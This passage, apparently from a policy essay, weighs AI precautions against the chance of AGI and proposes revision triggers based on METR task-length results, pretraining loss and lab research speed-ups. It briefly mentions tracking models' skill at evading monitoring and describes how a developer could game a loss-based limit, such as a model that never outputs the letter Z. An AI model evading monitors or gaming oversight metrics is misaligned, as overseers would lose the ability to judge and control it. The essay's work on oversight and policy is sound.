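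| Research tied to current models | Moderate | Yes, for present systems | Months to years | Begin now; size depends on the consensus |
| Research independent of current models | Moderate | Partly | Many years | Begin now |
| Licensing | High | Disputed | Years | Prepare now; adoption depends on the consensus |
| A pause | Very high | Little | Days for one company, years for a treaty | Prepare now; adoption depends on the consensus and on who takes part |

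Testing, incident reporting and basic security are justified at almost any probability of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection however AI develops.

The sceptical majority's view matters most directly for research. Some control research, such as tools that interpret a language model's internal activity, depends on how current models work, so it would help with AGI mainly if current methods produce it. Other research, such as ways for one country to check how another is using its computing centres, would be useful with any kind of AI. In the earlier illustration, current methods had a 20% chance of being enough and the overall chance of AGI was 40%, so research tied to current models would have to be twice as effective per pound to be equally valuable. If current methods had a 40% chance and the chance of finding a missing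 idea stayed the same, the overall chance would be 55%, and the tied research would have to be only about 1.4 times as effective. A planner who trusts the AAAI's respondents should move some money towards research that would still be useful if methods changed. The tied research still deserves funding, because it helps with the systems people use now and is more likely to be ready if the insiders are right.

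The threshold for licensing probably falls in the disputed range. Licensing would burden companies that have done nothing wrong, and it could strengthen the largest ones, since they can most easily afford lawyers. It is also slow. The EU's AI Act took more than four years to go from proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models. Planners can reduce the delay by preparing for licensing before deciding whether to adopt it. A government can train inspectors, draft rules and decide which models the rules would cover for a fraction of what a licensing system would cost, and those steps take up much of the lead time. An expiry date would make any licensing law easier to drop if current methods stalled.

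A pause is the precaution that gives up the most, because everyone would have to do without whatever medicines and other benefits the delayed systems would have brought. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that it is time for one. Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim that the figure is precise. He expects the basic disputes about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, in which case waiting for them to be settled has little value.

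Someone could accept all of that and still oppose a particular pause because it wouldn't work. Suppose a pause costs 10 and the loss is 100. If the pause averts half the loss, its threshold probability is 20%. If it averts a fifth, the threshold is 50%. If it averts only a twentieth, perhaps because one country stops and the others carry on, it isn't worth the cost even if AGI is certain. Szilard's attempt at secrecy similarly failed when Joliot published. For governments that might one day want a pause, the most useful early step is therefore to develop ways to check that everyone has stopped. That work could take years, and it costs far less than stopping.

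## How to revise the plan as evidence comes in

A year of new results can substantially change the probability of AGI. A plan therefore needs triggers, which are observations that planners agree in advance will start, strengthen or relax a precaution. Writing them down early helps, because people who already favour or oppose a precaution will find support for their view in almost any result.

### How existing plans treat a stall

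Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, explicitly assumes that AI development will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. Its researchers argue that more computation, more data and better algorithms have produced most of the progress so far, and that all three trends should continue for several years. They also consider it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer safety techniques that developers can quickly add to the systems they already train. They accept that a different paradigm would force them to revisit the plan. Some of it would probably still apply, since limiting what a system can reach and monitoring what it does depend less on how developers built it.

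Governments' advisers have avoided choosing a single forecast of AI progress. Bengio and colleagues considered a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration all plausible by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Scenarios like these keep planners from overlooking a possibility, but planners still have to decide when to switch from preparing for one to preparing for another.

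Companies' safety frameworks don't need a forecast, because they require stronger safeguards only once a model shows a particular dangerous ability. If current methods stall before then, the requirement never takes effect. But a company learns that it needs a safeguard only when the dangerous model already exists, which is too late for safeguards that take a long time to develop.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is far off. The paper also warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to challenge it for years, without any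 dramatic change in policy. People dispute what each milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

This is a good objection to automatic responses, but planners who commit to nothing can always put off a decision. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that requires a decision rather than the precaution itself. A named body would then have, say, 60 days to either adopt the planned measure or publish its reasons for refusing.

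### Task length

METR's task-length measure is the best-known sign of progress. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, lets AI agents attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is the figure METR reports. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Two headline figures for the same model can therefore differ fourfold if one uses 50% success and the other 80%.

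*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The measurements are much less precise than the trend suggests. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was 12 times the lower, so the uncertainty about one model was larger than a year's growth. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly every task in the set. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

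Some researchers think the data already show a slowdown coming. An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it nears its midpoint. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's data and found that the midpoint had passed. *METR Time Horizons* sketched a milder slowdown, with doublings taking seven months again by the end of 2026. Neither slowdown has happened so far. Since February, the longest measured task has grown from about 12 hours to about 40, although METR changed the set of tasks in between.

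A more serious problem is that most of the tasks have answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Task length could therefore keep doubling while models stay poor at the judgement that AGI requires.

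### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word or piece of a word, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct piece a probability of about 40%, since e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40.

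OpenAI published its record in November, using text from its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

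In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. The acceleration is surprising because returns to extra computation normally diminish.

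The steep line may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the line shows OpenAI catching up and will flatten once it has. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen text is small. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computation, which would show how much of the gain came from using more of it. Results from a few more models should help to settle this, so planners need not decide yet.

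Loss has been a poor indicator of a stall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reinforcement learning and extra thinking time transformed what the models could do in that period. A planner who relied only on loss would have declared a stall in 2025 and relaxed precautions just before the sharpest improvement on record.

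Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. By his figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Kaplan would also track overall ability after training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

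### Tests of AI doing AI research

Whether AI can do AI research matters to both sides of the argument. AI with that ability would speed up progress on current methods and help people find whatever those methods lack.

The most direct test would be to have a model try to invent a training method as good as one that people recently devised and the model has never seen. Evaluators would need a supply of unpublished methods, because new methods soon end up in the training data.

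In July, METR (2026) pointed out that the problems in existing benchmarks often don't resemble frontier research. An agent might solve textbook problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A gain on checkable tasks is only weak evidence that AI can supply the new ideas that sceptics think are missing.

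METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another approach. METR randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to speed up a training program. After 4.4 hours, participants with the newer model, Fable 5, matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up from one generation of models to a later one, although this was a pilot with a single task.

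### The pace inside the laboratories

METR has also tried to measure the pace of a whole laboratory. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, which shows that such polls are a poor measure of a company's pace.

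Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, offers an explanation: OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. If Anthropic simply got the same benefit later, its speed-up needn't lead to another. If AI caused most of the speed-up, as METR guesses, better AI could produce more. A second doubling at either company would favour METR's explanation.

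Repeated expert panels cover questions that nobody can measure directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is useful because it asks largely the same people the same questions, so a change in its current estimate of about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 would probably mean that members had changed their minds. But panel members see the same METR task-length charts as everyone else, so a planner who has already accounted for those charts would be counting the same evidence twice by also adjusting for the panel's reaction to them.

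### How far a stall should lower the estimate

In the earlier illustration, the chance that current methods are enough (*q*) was 20%. If they are not enough, the chance that somebody finds the missing idea in time (*r*) was 25%. The overall chance of AGI (*P*) was 40%.

Now suppose that progress nearly stops for a year. The planner would expect such a year 60% of the time if current methods were going to fall short, and 10% of the time if they were going to succeed. (Both figures are invented.) Bayes' rule then gives

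q = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 4%

P = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 28%

The planner has almost given up on current methods, but the chance of AGI has fallen by less than a third. A precaution with a threshold of 25% is still worth taking. It stops being worth taking only if *r* falls too, for instance because investors leave. If *r* fell to 15%, *P* would be 18%. The planner should therefore require evidence about the search for new ideas, as well as evidence of a stall, before dropping an expensive precaution.

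Evidence that current methods are enough can have a larger effect. Suppose a model matches a human training method it has not seen, and the planner had given this a 60% chance if current methods were enough and 20% if they were not. Then *q* rises to 43% and *P* to 57%. A model that can invent training methods would also help find missing ideas. If that raises *r* to 40%, *P* rises to 66%.

### A worked set of triggers

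The numbers in this table are defensible, but a planner could reasonably choose different ones. The last column shows where each trigger stood in early December 2026.

| Observation | What it suggests | What changes | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stops falling but nothing else slows | Very little | Nothing | Loss is falling quickly |
| Task length less than doubles in 12 months, across five leading models from at least two companies | Possible stall | No new expensive precautions; research tied to current models stops growing | Not met |
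| The same for 24 months, with no gain on unseen research problems, confirmed by evaluators who can see unreleased models | Stall | Research money moves to work that would suit any kind of AI | Not met |
| A stall, and two yearly expert panels put *r* below 10% for the next decade | AGI unlikely soon by any method | Licensing lapses on its expiry date; a small team keeps the pause plans up to date | Not met; the panels would need a new question |
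| Task length doubles within six months | No stall yet | The plan continues | Met |
| AI completes half of a varied set of software projects that take people several weeks | Current methods still gaining | Legislators vote on the licensing law already drafted | Close: about one week |
| AI matches unseen human training methods in two separate tests | Higher *q* and *r* | The planner recalculates and adopts whatever now passes its threshold | Not shown |
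| A model keeps improving at an unfamiliar job for three months without retraining | The sceptics' best objection is failing | Research tied to current models grows | Not shown |
| Two quarterly outside assessments find a laboratory moving at three times its earlier pace, mostly because of AI | Possible runaway improvement | Governments open talks on a pause; the laboratory delays its next large training run | One assessment, at about twice |

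Testing, incident reporting and basic security don't have a trigger for relaxing, because a stall would leave existing systems in use.

The stall triggers require several models because single measurements are noisy. Suppose a planner compares two models released a year apart, each measurement is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, and the errors are independent. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the planner will wrongly measure less than one doubling about 4% of the time. If growth returns to a doubling every seven months, which is still fast, the false alarm rate is nearly 30%. The planner would also miss a complete stall about a fifth of the time.

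Under this scheme, planners relax precautions more slowly than they tighten them, because they may not have time to rebuild a slow-to-build precaution that they dropped by mistake. This could keep pointless rules in place for years. RAND researchers note that the harms of excessive caution are diffuse and easy to underrate, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Expiry dates partly correct for this by making supporters of an expensive measure argue for it again. When a stall does look likely, planners should first drop whatever they could restart quickly. A ministry can suspend a reporting form and bring it back within a month, whereas an inspection team takes years to train.

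### When triggers fail

A trigger can come too late if a precaution takes years to prepare. Suppose one takes two years and has to be ready before AI can complete a software project that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. At the present rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about a hundredfold in two years, so work has to start when models reach 20 hours. They passed that level some time this year. If the precaution were a law that took 52 months, as the EU's AI Act did, work would have to start when models could complete only tasks that take a person about five minutes. For precautions like these, planners should start preparing now and use triggers only to decide whether to finish.

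Companies also hold most of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help competitors go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting figures on AI's share of AI research, oversight of AI agents and use of computation. Planners should try to make such reports compulsory, because a company can stop publishing voluntary ones when they become embarrassing. If the figures stop arriving, planners should not take that as a sign of a stall.

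A deliberate slowdown could look like a stall too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants laboratories to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss would then stop falling because the laboratories had chosen to stop. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, it could catch up very quickly, and a planner who had mistaken the agreement for a stall would be unprepared.

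Any measure that triggers restrictions gives companies a reason to manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, so it would never fall below a minimum allowed loss, however capable it was. An auditor would catch this trick, but might miss a subtler change to the training data.

Finally, when people get close to a threshold, they argue about whether it has been crossed. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe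 from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

When an estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a company that reports it has not reached the threshold of 2 and an outsider who suspects it has can both be acting in good faith. Planners should therefore decide in advance how to treat uncertainty, for example by counting a threshold as crossed once there is a one-in-four chance that it has been. Someone outside the company should make that judgement, and any change to the threshold should apply only to models not yet tested.
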